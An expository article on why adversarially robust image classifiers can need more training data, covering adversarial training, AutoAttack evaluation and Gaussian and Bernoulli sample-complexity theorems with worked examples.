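# How much data adversarially robust classifiers need, and what extra data buys

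## Robust error, adversarial training and what "needing more data" means

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Ordinary training makes classifiers accurate on new images that resemble the training set, but anyone who knows the network's weights can usually find a change to an image, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example. The main remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on such images, but it only partly works. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proposed a statistical reason: a training set large enough to make a network accurate may be far too small to make it robust. That proposal can mean several things, and distinguishing them requires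 some definitions.

### Adversarial examples and robust error

An input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the classifier. An adversary may add any perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set, and succeeds if $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. The set must be small enough that $y$ remains the correct label for every perturbed input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) includes this condition in its definition. Most work uses the set of all $\delta$ whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm of $\delta$ is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ adversary can change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 adversary can use the whole budget on a few pixels.

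Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplane, cat, truck and so on), 50,000 of them for training. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $d = 3072$. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which lets each value move by about 3% of its range. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The two budgets allow very different perturbations. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so robust accuracy under one norm is a poor guide to robust accuracy under the other. A second common dataset, SVHN (Street View House Numbers), has photographs of digits at the same resolution, with about 73,000 in the training set.

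The standard error of $f$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, unmodified input. Its robust error is the probability that a fresh input has at least one allowed perturbation that $f$ mislabels:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\exists\, x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\,\big].$$

Since the adversary may also leave the input alone, robust error is never below standard error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

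For a linear classifier the adversary's best move has a closed form. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let $f(x)$ be the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The classifier is right when the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. A perturbation adds $y\,w_i\delta_i$ to the margin at each coordinate, and the worst the adversary can do there is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, by moving the coordinate a full $\varepsilon$ against the label. Under an ℓ∞ budget the choice at one coordinate does not restrict the choice at another, so the adversary does this everywhere:

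$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle \;=\; y\langle w,x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|.$$

For $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $y = +1$, the margin is $0.8 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8$ and $\|w\|_1 = 3.5$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst-case margin is 0.45, so no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it is $-0.075$, so an adversarial example exists.

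The effect is much larger in high dimension than in the three-coordinate example. Suppose an input has 3,072 coordinates, all weights equal 1, and each coordinate leans towards the correct class by 0.02. The margin is about 61, and a budget of 8/255 removes about 96, enough to make the classifier wrong. Each coordinate changes only slightly, but all the changes push the same way. The formula also hints at why the amount of data could matter. A classifier fitted to few examples has some noise in every weight. These errors partly cancel in the margin on an ordinary input, but they enter $\|w\|_1$ as absolute values and add up.

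### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With network weights $\theta$, loss $L$ and allowed set $S$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produced. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ budget runs as follows:

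1. Start at a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image, then return to step 2.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from $x$, which on a linear classifier gives the worst perturbation derived above. A network's loss is nonlinear within the budget, so one step can miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM at large budgets overfitted to its narrow set of perturbations and were not robust to PGD. For CIFAR-10, they trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale.

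Danskin's theorem guarantees that following gradients taken at the attacked image reduces the min-max objective if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence for this in the networks they examined, but not proof, and plain PGD turned out to be badly misleading for many later defences.

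### Why the attack has to be strong and the same for everyone

One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Only the last figure is close to the network's robust accuracy, and even that is too high if a stronger attack exists. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard (no known method does it in reasonable time for large networks). An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a researcher who uses a weak one, through carelessness or bad luck, can report that a network is robust when it is not.

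Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to make robustness tests more reliable. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. The variety matters because a single attack can fail even when the network is vulnerable. For example, when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to use. One defended CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy against the PGD version with that loss but 40.22% against the full ensemble.

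Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is a large part of why adversarial training outlasted most of its rivals.

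RobustBench is the public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It fixes the dataset, norm and budget, reruns AutoAttack independently and marks entries that used extra data. It excludes classifiers with zero input gradients, randomness in their predictions or an optimization loop at prediction time, because such designs tend to defeat standard attacks without making the network more robust. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The designers of one model on the leaderboard had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack found 18.50%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack lowered this to 7.40%. RobustBench therefore lists a "best known" figure beside AutoAttack's. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry for ℓ∞ at 8/255 had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The entry below it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. A normally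 trained network on the same list had 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

The top five entries lie about three points apart, while a weak attack's estimate of robustness can be off by thirty. A claim that a new source of data improved robustness by a few points is therefore meaningful only if the same strong attack produced both numbers. New work still follows the protocol. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applies AutoAttack at 8/255 to the full CIFAR-10 test set, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test available.

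### Three quantities that go by the name of "the gap"

The sample complexity of a learning task is the number of training examples a learner needs to bring its error below a chosen target, say 1%, with high probability over the draw of the examples. Robust sample complexity is defined the same way, with robust error in place of standard error. The sample-complexity gap is the difference between the two on the same distribution, though it is often expressed as a ratio in theorems. The gap is a property of the task and can't be measured from a single trained network.

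The robust generalization gap of a trained model is its robust accuracy on the training set minus its robust accuracy on the test set. Schmidt and colleagues opened their paper with the example of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 that fitted its training set almost perfectly under attack but reached 47% robust accuracy on test images, a gap of about 50 points.

Other papers use "gap" for the difference between a robustly trained model and a normally trained one on the same test set, usually in standard accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs. The network architecture that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached a standard accuracy of 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget with normally trained networks of the same architecture or, in 55 cases, a related one. The robust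 models' standard accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. Compared with the best normally trained model of any architecture, it was 12.01 points lower on average, so the size of this gap depends heavily on the baseline.

The invented numbers below show how far the three can come apart. "Examples needed" means examples needed for 10% error.

| Invented task | Examples needed: standard / robust | Size of the training set used | Robust accuracy: training / test | Standard test accuracy: normal / robust training |
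|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 / 50,000 (gap 49,000) | 100,000 | 95% / 95% (gap 0) | 97% / 97% (gap 0) |
| B | 1,000 / 1,000 (gap 0) | 200 | 100% / 60% (gap 40) | 70% / 70% (gap 0) |
| C | 1,000 / 1,000 (gap 0) | 100,000 | 91% / 91% (gap 0) | 99% / 92% (gap 7) |

Task A needs fifty times more data for robustness than for accuracy, but the model in the table was trained on enough, so its training and test figures agree. In task B robustness needs no more data than accuracy, but the model generalizes very poorly because 200 examples are too few for either. In task C the robust model loses seven points of standard accuracy despite having plenty of data, and more data would not help. The most robust classifier for that task may simply be less accurate.

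A 50-point drop on CIFAR-10 therefore does not by itself show that robust training needs more data than standard training. Schmidt and colleagues claimed only that the difficulty of robust training stems "at least partially" from a larger sample complexity. Testing that claim on real images requires training on subsets of different sizes and comparing the learning curves for standard and robust accuracy. They did this too, and on SVHN standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

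### One distribution, or the worst one

Theorems about sample complexity come in two kinds, and some of them look contradictory until one checks which kind they are. A distribution-specific result describes data of a stated form. Schmidt and colleagues proved theirs for two Gaussian clouds, one per class: a single example is enough for 1% standard error, while low robust error can take a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. ("Distribution" is slightly loose here. A learner that knew the exact distribution would need no examples, so the theorem draws the class centres at random and hides them from the learner.)

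A distribution-free result fixes a class of classifiers instead and asks how many examples are enough whatever the distribution. The standard measure of a class is its VC dimension $V$, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that if some classifier in the class has zero robust error, then on the order of

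$$\frac{V + \log(1/\eta)}{\alpha}$$

examples are enough to reach robust error $\alpha$ with probability $1-\eta$. This holds for every distribution and every rule about which perturbations are allowed. Up to constants it is also the number that ordinary learning needs in the worst case. They conclude that robustness has no additional distribution-free statistical cost. Omar Montasser reached the same result for this setting slightly earlier in 2026, by another method.

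The two theorems are compatible because the worst case for accuracy and the worst case for robustness need not be the same distribution. Suppose there are only two distributions, P and Q. On P, accuracy takes 1 example and robustness takes 100. On Q, both take 10,000. The worst case is then 10,000 for both, so robustness needs no extra data in the distribution-free sense, but on P it still needs a hundred times as much. Something similar happens with the actual theorems. Linear classifiers through the origin in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d$, so the distribution-free bound is of order $d$, well above the $\sqrt d$ needed for the Gaussian data. Those data are unusually easy to classify accurately, which leaves room for robustness to need many more examples.

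The distribution-free result also depends on which learners are allowed. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro constructed a class of VC dimension one and a perturbation rule for which every learner that must output a member of the class fails. These learners include the idealized form of adversarial training, which picks the class member with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this failure by voting. Their learner trains a robust classifier on each subset of the data and predicts the majority label, so the resulting classifier need not belong to the original class. With $m$ examples there are $2^m$ subsets. Sampling the subsets at random reduces the number of training runs, but the number their guarantee requires can still grow exponentially with $V$. They leave open whether a vote among a manageable number of adversarially trained networks would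 improve robust accuracy on test images.

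## The Gaussian model: why robust classification can need many more samples

The data for which Schmidt and colleagues proved their separation are about as simple as a classification task can be. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ has $d$ independent standard normal entries. Inputs with label $+1$ form a round cloud around the vector $\theta$, and inputs with label $-1$ form an identical cloud around $-\theta$. The learner knows everything about this set-up except $\theta$.

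The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise $\sigma$ in each coordinate is of order $d^{1/4}$, which is far larger than 1 when $d$ is large. A single coordinate therefore carries almost no information about the label, and a good classifier has to add up weak evidence from all of them.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, both kinds of error have a formula. On a fresh input the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is normal with mean $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Writing $\bar\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$,

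$$\text{robust error} = \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the standard error.

### One example for accuracy, order √d for robustness

Suppose the learner has one labelled example and uses $w = yx$ as its weights. Then $w$ is $\theta$ plus noise, $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ is about $d$, and $\|w\|_2$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ because the noise dominates. The ratio in the formula is therefore about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is at most a small enough constant times $d^{1/4}$, the standard error is at most 1% with high probability. Schmidt and colleagues chose the noise level so that one example would be enough for this accuracy.

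With $n$ examples, the natural choice of weights is the average of the vectors $y_ix_i$, which this section calls the sample-mean classifier. Schmidt and colleagues proved that its robust error is at most 1%, with high probability, once $n$ exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. This holds for budgets from $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ up to $\tfrac14$; below that range, one example is enough for robustness too. The requirement grows this way because averaging leaves noise in each weight, with standard deviation about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ and mean absolute value about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The adversary therefore removes roughly $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$ from a margin of about $d$, and the margin stays positive when $n$ is larger than about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, the required $n$ is also of order $\sqrt d$ for a fixed budget.

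The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on the number of samples that any learning algorithm needs. Let $\theta$ be random, with independent standard normal coordinates, and let $\sigma$ be a constant times $d^{1/4}$. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, then every learning algorithm has expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, whatever its computing power and whatever kind of classifier it returns. No lower bound on the error could exceed one half, since a classifier that always answers $+1$ is right on half the inputs whatever the adversary does.

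### The proof of the lower bound

The proof takes the learner's point of view after it has seen the data. Write $\bar z$ for the average of the $n$ vectors $y_ix_i$. Before the data arrive, $\theta$ is a standard normal vector. By Bayes' rule, afterwards it is normal with mean

$$\hat\mu = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

and variance $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n)$ in each coordinate. The vector $\hat\mu$ is the learner's best guess at $\theta$. When $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the guess lies close to zero, because the data have barely moved the learner from its prior.

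As far as the learner can tell, a new input with label $+1$ comes from a normal distribution centred on $\hat\mu$, and one with label $-1$ comes from a normal distribution with the same covariance centred on $-\hat\mu$. If no coordinate of $\hat\mu$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $\hat\mu$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both distributions are then centred on the origin, so the perturbed input gives the learner no information about its label.

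To turn this into an error rate, let $A_+$ and $A_-$ be the sets of inputs that the classifier labels $+1$ and $-1$, and let $P_0$ be the distribution centred on the origin. The error on positive inputs is at least $P_0(A_-)$, and the error on negative inputs is at least $P_0(A_+)$. Every input belongs to exactly one of the two sets, so these probabilities add to 1 and the average error is at least one half.

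It remains to find how often $\hat\mu$ fits inside the budget. Over random draws of $\theta$ and the data, each coordinate of $\hat\mu$ is normal with mean zero and variance $n/(\sigma^2+n)$. Hence

$$\text{expected robust error} \;\ge\; \frac12\,\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\right],$$

where $v$ is a standard normal vector in $d$ dimensions. With probability at least $1-1/d$, the largest entry of such a vector is no bigger than $2\sqrt{2\log d}$. The event inside the brackets is therefore almost certain when $n\le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, and putting in $\sigma^2\sim\sqrt d$ gives the theorem.

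In this argument, the adversary only has to cancel what the learner has learned about $\theta$, which is very little when there are few examples. It could not cancel $\theta$ itself, because a budget of 0.5 is too small to cancel a coordinate of size 1.

The perturbation also depends only on the training set and the input's label, so the adversary can compute $\hat\mu$ once and use it against every test input and every classifier trained on those data. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to transferability, where an adversarial example made for one neural network often fools another. They also note that the bound does not require an adversary who reacts to individual inputs. It applies equally if the two class centres move by up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate between training and testing.

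### A worked example

The constants in the published upper bound make it awkward to illustrate. The proof assumes $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ and uses $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, which comes to 40,000 when $d=10^8$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. But at noise that low ($\sigma\approx 3.1$), the formula above gives negligible robust error after a single example. A noisier case shows the gap better, and the formula applies to it directly.

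When $d=10^8$, $\sigma^2=4{,}000$ (so $\sigma\approx 63$), $\varepsilon=0.5$, and every coordinate of $\theta$ equals 1, a classifier with equal weights on all coordinates has robust error $\bar\Phi(79)$, which is effectively zero. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the only question is how many examples the learner needs to find one.

For the sample-mean classifier, each weight is 1 plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With a hundred million coordinates, the sums in the formula are very close to their expected values, and using those values gives the following figures.

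| Examples | Noise in each weight | Average absolute weight | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 50.5 | 0.6% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 5.1 | practically 0 | practically 100% |
| 640 | 2.5 | 2.15 | practically 0 | 99.9996% |
| 760 | 2.29 | 2.00 | practically 0 | about 50% |
| 830 | 2.20 | 1.93 | practically 0 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.79 | practically 0 | about $10^{-13}$ |

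After one example, the mean margin per coordinate is 1, and the adversary can reduce it by 25. The adversary wins as long as half the average absolute weight is more than 1. The rough estimate $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ gives 640 examples, which is too few because it counts only the noise in each weight and omits the signal. Standard error falls below one in a trillion by the tenth example, so someone who watched only that number would stop collecting data long before the classifier was robust.

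The threshold also follows from the signs of the weights. A weight with the correct sign adds half its size to the worst-case margin, because the adversary can move the coordinate's mean from 1 to 0.5. A weight with the wrong sign subtracts one and a half times its size. The classifier is therefore robust only if more than three quarters of its total weight has the correct sign, while slightly more than half is enough for standard accuracy in so many dimensions. The share with the correct sign is 73% at 640 examples and 78% at 1,000.

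The lower bound for the same $d$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ is much weaker than these figures. With 27 examples, it implies that every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least 45%. With 35 examples, the bound on the error is close to zero, and the simpler version with $8\log d$ rules out only sample sizes up to about 7. The gap between 27 and 830 is a factor of about thirty.

### The best robust rule

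Most of that distance turns out to come from the two proofs and not from the problem itself. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found the best possible robust classifier for two Gaussian classes with known means $\pm\mu$. For an ℓ∞ budget and spherical noise, the rule moves each coordinate of $\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero, and uses the result as weights. A coordinate smaller than $\varepsilon$ gets no weight at all, since the adversary can erase it. The lowest achievable robust error is

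$$\bar\Phi\big(\|\mu-z\|_2/\sigma\big), \qquad z_i = \text{the part of } \mu_i \text{ that the budget can cancel}.$$

No classifier, linear or not, has lower robust error than the linear rule. The proof uses the same kind of shift as before, with the adversary moving the class centres to $\pm(\mu-z)$. The overlap of the two shifted Gaussians sets a minimum error for any classifier, and the linear rule attains exactly that error.

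This rule can be very different from the usual one. Suppose $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, and $\mu$ has one coordinate equal to 3 and a hundred equal to 0.4. The classifier with weights $\mu$ has the lowest possible standard error, about 3 in 10 million, but its robust error is 24%. The robust rule uses only the large coordinate, which lowers the robust error to 0.6% but raises the standard error to 0.13%. The sample-mean classifier approaches weights $\mu$ as data accumulate, so its robust error would stay near 24% no matter how much more data it had.

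The same result also solves the learning problem when $\theta$ is random. After $n$ examples, the learner has to separate two Gaussian classes with known centres $\pm\hat\mu$, so the best it can do is apply the robust rule to $\hat\mu$. Bhagoji and colleagues could therefore calculate the exact minimum error for every $n$, where Schmidt and colleagues had a bound. If the mean in the worked example is random instead of all ones, the minimum expected robust error is 49.5% with 50 examples, 37% with 100 and 0.9% with 200.

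The earlier bound stops at 27 because it counts only those draws in which the budget covers every coordinate of $\hat\mu$. With a hundred million coordinates, a few soon exceed the budget slightly. The bound then excludes the draw, even though the excess gives the learner almost no information.

Most of the remaining gap, from 200 to 830 examples, comes from using the sample-mean classifier. Suppose the learner instead applies the robust rule for $\hat\mu$ to data from the all-ones mean, without knowing that the mean is all ones. With 250 examples, the rule keeps only the coordinates whose average is above 8.5 or below −8.5. These are about 4% of the coordinates, and 78% of them have the correct sign, compared with 60% of all coordinates. Discarding the other 96% raises the share of correctly signed weight above three quarters, and the formula gives 0.9% robust error. Robust classification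 therefore does need extra data in this example, but a good rule needs about 250 examples, while the sample mean needs 830.

Bhagoji and colleagues note that their formula also closes the logarithmic gap between the two theorems. The lower bound has the right growth rate. For the error to be small, the squared amount by which a coordinate of $\hat\mu$ exceeds the budget in magnitude must average about $1/\sqrt d$. Because normal tails shrink so fast, this happens when $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{\log d}$ standard deviations of a coordinate of $\hat\mu$. The variance of a coordinate is about $n/\sigma^2$ for small $n$, so the learner needs $n\approx\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/\log d$ samples to leading order. For a random mean, the number of samples needed for robustness therefore grows like $\sqrt d/\log d$, slightly slower than the $\sqrt d$ usually quoted.

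### When the adversary takes the signal away

In the worked example, a nearly perfect robust classifier exists, but the learner lacks the data to find it. The adversary can also make the task itself harder, in which case data has a different effect. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) separated these two sources of difficulty in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*.

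A task's adversarial signal-to-noise ratio $r$ is the distance between the class centres, in units of the noise, after the adversary has pushed them together as far as the budget allows. For spherical noise with $\sigma=1$, this is $r=2\|\mu-z\|_2$, and the lowest possible robust error is $\bar\Phi(r/2)$. With no adversary, $r$ is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio $2\|\mu\|_2$.

Two tasks with the same ordinary ratio can have completely different adversarial ones. Dan and colleagues set $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=6/\sqrt d$ and compare two means of length 6:

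- $\mu_1=\tfrac{6}{\sqrt d}(1,1,\dots,1)$. Each coordinate is exactly as large as the budget. The adversary erases all of them, $r=0$, and no classifier has robust error below one half.
- $\mu_2=(6,0,\dots,0)$. The adversary can only reduce the 6 to $6-6/\sqrt d$. For large $d$ the lowest robust error is close to $\bar\Phi(6)$, about one in a billion.

Without an adversary, both tasks have that same tiny error. No amount of data would help with the first task, even if a learning curve might make that seem possible.

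Bhagoji and colleagues tested whether image data resemble the hopeless case. If two images from different classes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the adversary can turn both into the same image, and any classifier must get one of them wrong. Pairing up as many such images as possible gives a minimum error for every classifier. They did this with 2,000 training images from each of two classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). For ℓ∞ budgets, the minimum was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which is large enough for the adversary to make any two images identical. This is some reason to think that real classes are not like $\mu_1$ at a budget of 8/255. It is not conclusive, because a few thousand images in such a high-dimensional space can be far apart even where the full distributions overlap.

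When $r$ is not zero, Dan and colleagues ask how quickly a learner approaches the best possible robust error. Their algorithm estimates the mean and covariance from the data and computes the optimal robust rule as if the estimates were exact. Its excess error, meaning its robust error minus the lowest possible one, is of order

$$e^{-r^2/8}\;\frac{d}{n},$$

apart from a factor of $r$. The exponential is the height of the normal curve at $r/2$, which converts a small mistake in the weights into a change in error. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than lower-order terms in $r$. For that they showed that a robust task with ratio $r$ is at least as hard as an ordinary task with the same ratio, because the adversary can always choose to shift the class centres and leave it at that.

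The dependence on $d$ and $n$ is the same as in ordinary classification, so in this setting an adversary does not slow learning down in $n$. It costs the learner signal, by lowering $r$. Dividing the robust rate by the standard rate for the same data gives

$$\frac{e^{-\|\mu-z\|^2/2}}{e^{-\|\mu\|^2/2}} = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac12\big(\|\mu\|^2-\|\mu-z\|^2\big)\Big)\;\ge\;1 .$$

(The paper prints the difference in the exponent the other way round. That would make the robust rate the faster one, against its own conclusion, so it is probably a slip.)

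With an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the adversary shortens $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$, and the factor becomes $\exp(\varepsilon\|\mu\|-\varepsilon^2/2)$. When $\|\mu\|=6$, a budget of 0.1 multiplies the excess error by 1.8, and a budget of 1 multiplies it by about 245. Larger values of $\varepsilon\|\mu\|$ can make the factor polynomial or exponential in $d$.

With the adversary, reaching the same absolute excess error takes 245 times as many examples. But the adversary also raises the best achievable error by a factor of about 290, from $\bar\Phi(6)$ to $\bar\Phi(5)$. So coming within, say, 10% of the best achievable error takes roughly as many examples with the adversary as without.

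This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result because the two results describe different amounts of data. Dan and colleagues' rates hold as $n$ grows without limit, and their proof requires $n$ to be well above $d$ to estimate the covariance accurately. In the worked example, $n$ is under a thousand and $d$ is a hundred million, so the rates do not apply. Using them there would wrongly predict an excess error of essentially zero at 640 examples.

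### How much depends on the assumptions

The size of the gap depends heavily on the noise level. Schmidt and colleagues chose a low level at which one example is enough for accuracy, which makes the ratio between the robust and standard sample requirements as large as possible. If $\sigma$ rises from 63 to 1,000 while $d=10^8$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ stay fixed, the sample-mean classifier needs about 57,000 examples for 1% standard error and about 690,000 for 1% robust error. The ratio falls from 830 to 12. With much less noise than in the worked example, the gap disappears because one example is enough for both. Schmidt and colleagues mention this as one reason their bound might not apply to real images.

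The bound also depends on dimension. With $d=3072$, as for CIFAR-10, and $\sigma=d^{1/4}$, the explicit bound $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$ is $0.86\,\varepsilon^2$, which is less than one example for any budget $\varepsilon$ up to the typical size of a coordinate of $\theta$. The theorem therefore rules out no sample size at that dimension, and it cannot by itself explain a 50-point drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It does show that robust classification can need many more samples even when the data has no unusual features.

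The random mean is a subtler assumption. Averaging over $\theta$ shows that no algorithm does well on most means, so each algorithm fails on some of them, but it does not show that any particular mean is hard. Suppose the learner in the worked example knew in advance that all coordinates of $\theta$ were equal. It could add up the coordinates of a single labelled example to find the common sign, then use equal weights. That classifier would have robust error $\bar\Phi(79)$. Schmidt and colleagues similarly point out that the convolutional layers of a neural network already build in some knowledge of images, and that building in more might reduce the data that robustness requires. Dan and colleagues object instead that the earlier proofs require a random mean, whereas their own lower bound holds without any prior.

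The lower bound is stronger because it holds even when the learner knows the shape of the data. A learner that also had to discover that the classes were round and equally noisy could hardly need fewer examples. But the bound depends partly on that shape. Normal noise spreads each coordinate over a continuous range, so a classifier cannot tell a small change by the adversary from noise. If every coordinate were exactly $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier could undo the change by rounding, and Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust classification then needs no extra samples.

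## Data distributions where the extra cost shrinks or disappears

By 2018 several groups had trained networks that resisted sizeable ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, while robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed below 50%. Schmidt and colleagues built a second data model to explain the difference. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so in this Bernoulli model every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. The two classes are centred on opposite corners of a cube, $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The model generates an input by taking the corner for its class and flipping each coordinate independently with probability $\tfrac12-\tau$.

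### Rounding away the attack

Suppose $d=10^8$ and $\tau=0.01$, so that each coordinate agrees with its class corner 51% of the time. As in the Gaussian model, a learner with one labelled example can use $w=yx$ as its weights. On a fresh input the margin has mean $4\tau^2d=40{,}000$ and standard deviation about $\sqrt d=10{,}000$, so the classifier misclassifies about 3 in 100,000 unperturbed inputs. But every weight is $\pm1$, so an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon=0.01$ can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=1{,}000{,}000$, which makes the classifier fail on practically every input. Averaging the vectors $y_ix_i$ over more examples reduces the robust error, but getting it down to 1% takes about 510 examples.

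Other linear classifiers face much the same problem, because each example gives little information about each $\theta_i$. After $n$ examples, the learner's expected value for $\theta_i$ is typically of size $2\tau\sqrt n$. Whatever weights it chooses, $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ is then at most about $2\tau\sqrt n\,\|w\|_1$, and the mean margin on a fresh input is $2\tau$ times that. The adversary can reduce the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so it stays positive only if $4\tau^2\sqrt n$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, which requires $n$ of order $\varepsilon^2/\tau^4$. Schmidt and colleagues set $\tau$ at a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, where one example is enough for accuracy, and robustness then requires $n$ of order $\varepsilon^2d$. Their theorem has this form with an extra $\log d$ in the denominator. Linear classifiers can only handle budgets of order $\tau$ here, and at those budgets $\varepsilon^2d$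 is of order $\sqrt d$, the same order as the Gaussian model's $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ at constant $\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, no linear classifier has low robust error, even with unlimited data.

Adding a very small nonlinearity removes the problem. The classifier first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ if it is at least zero and to $-1$ otherwise, and then applies the linear rule. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate, so rounding recovers the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example keeps its error of 3 in 100,000 for every budget below 1, almost a hundred times the budget at which it failed without rounding.

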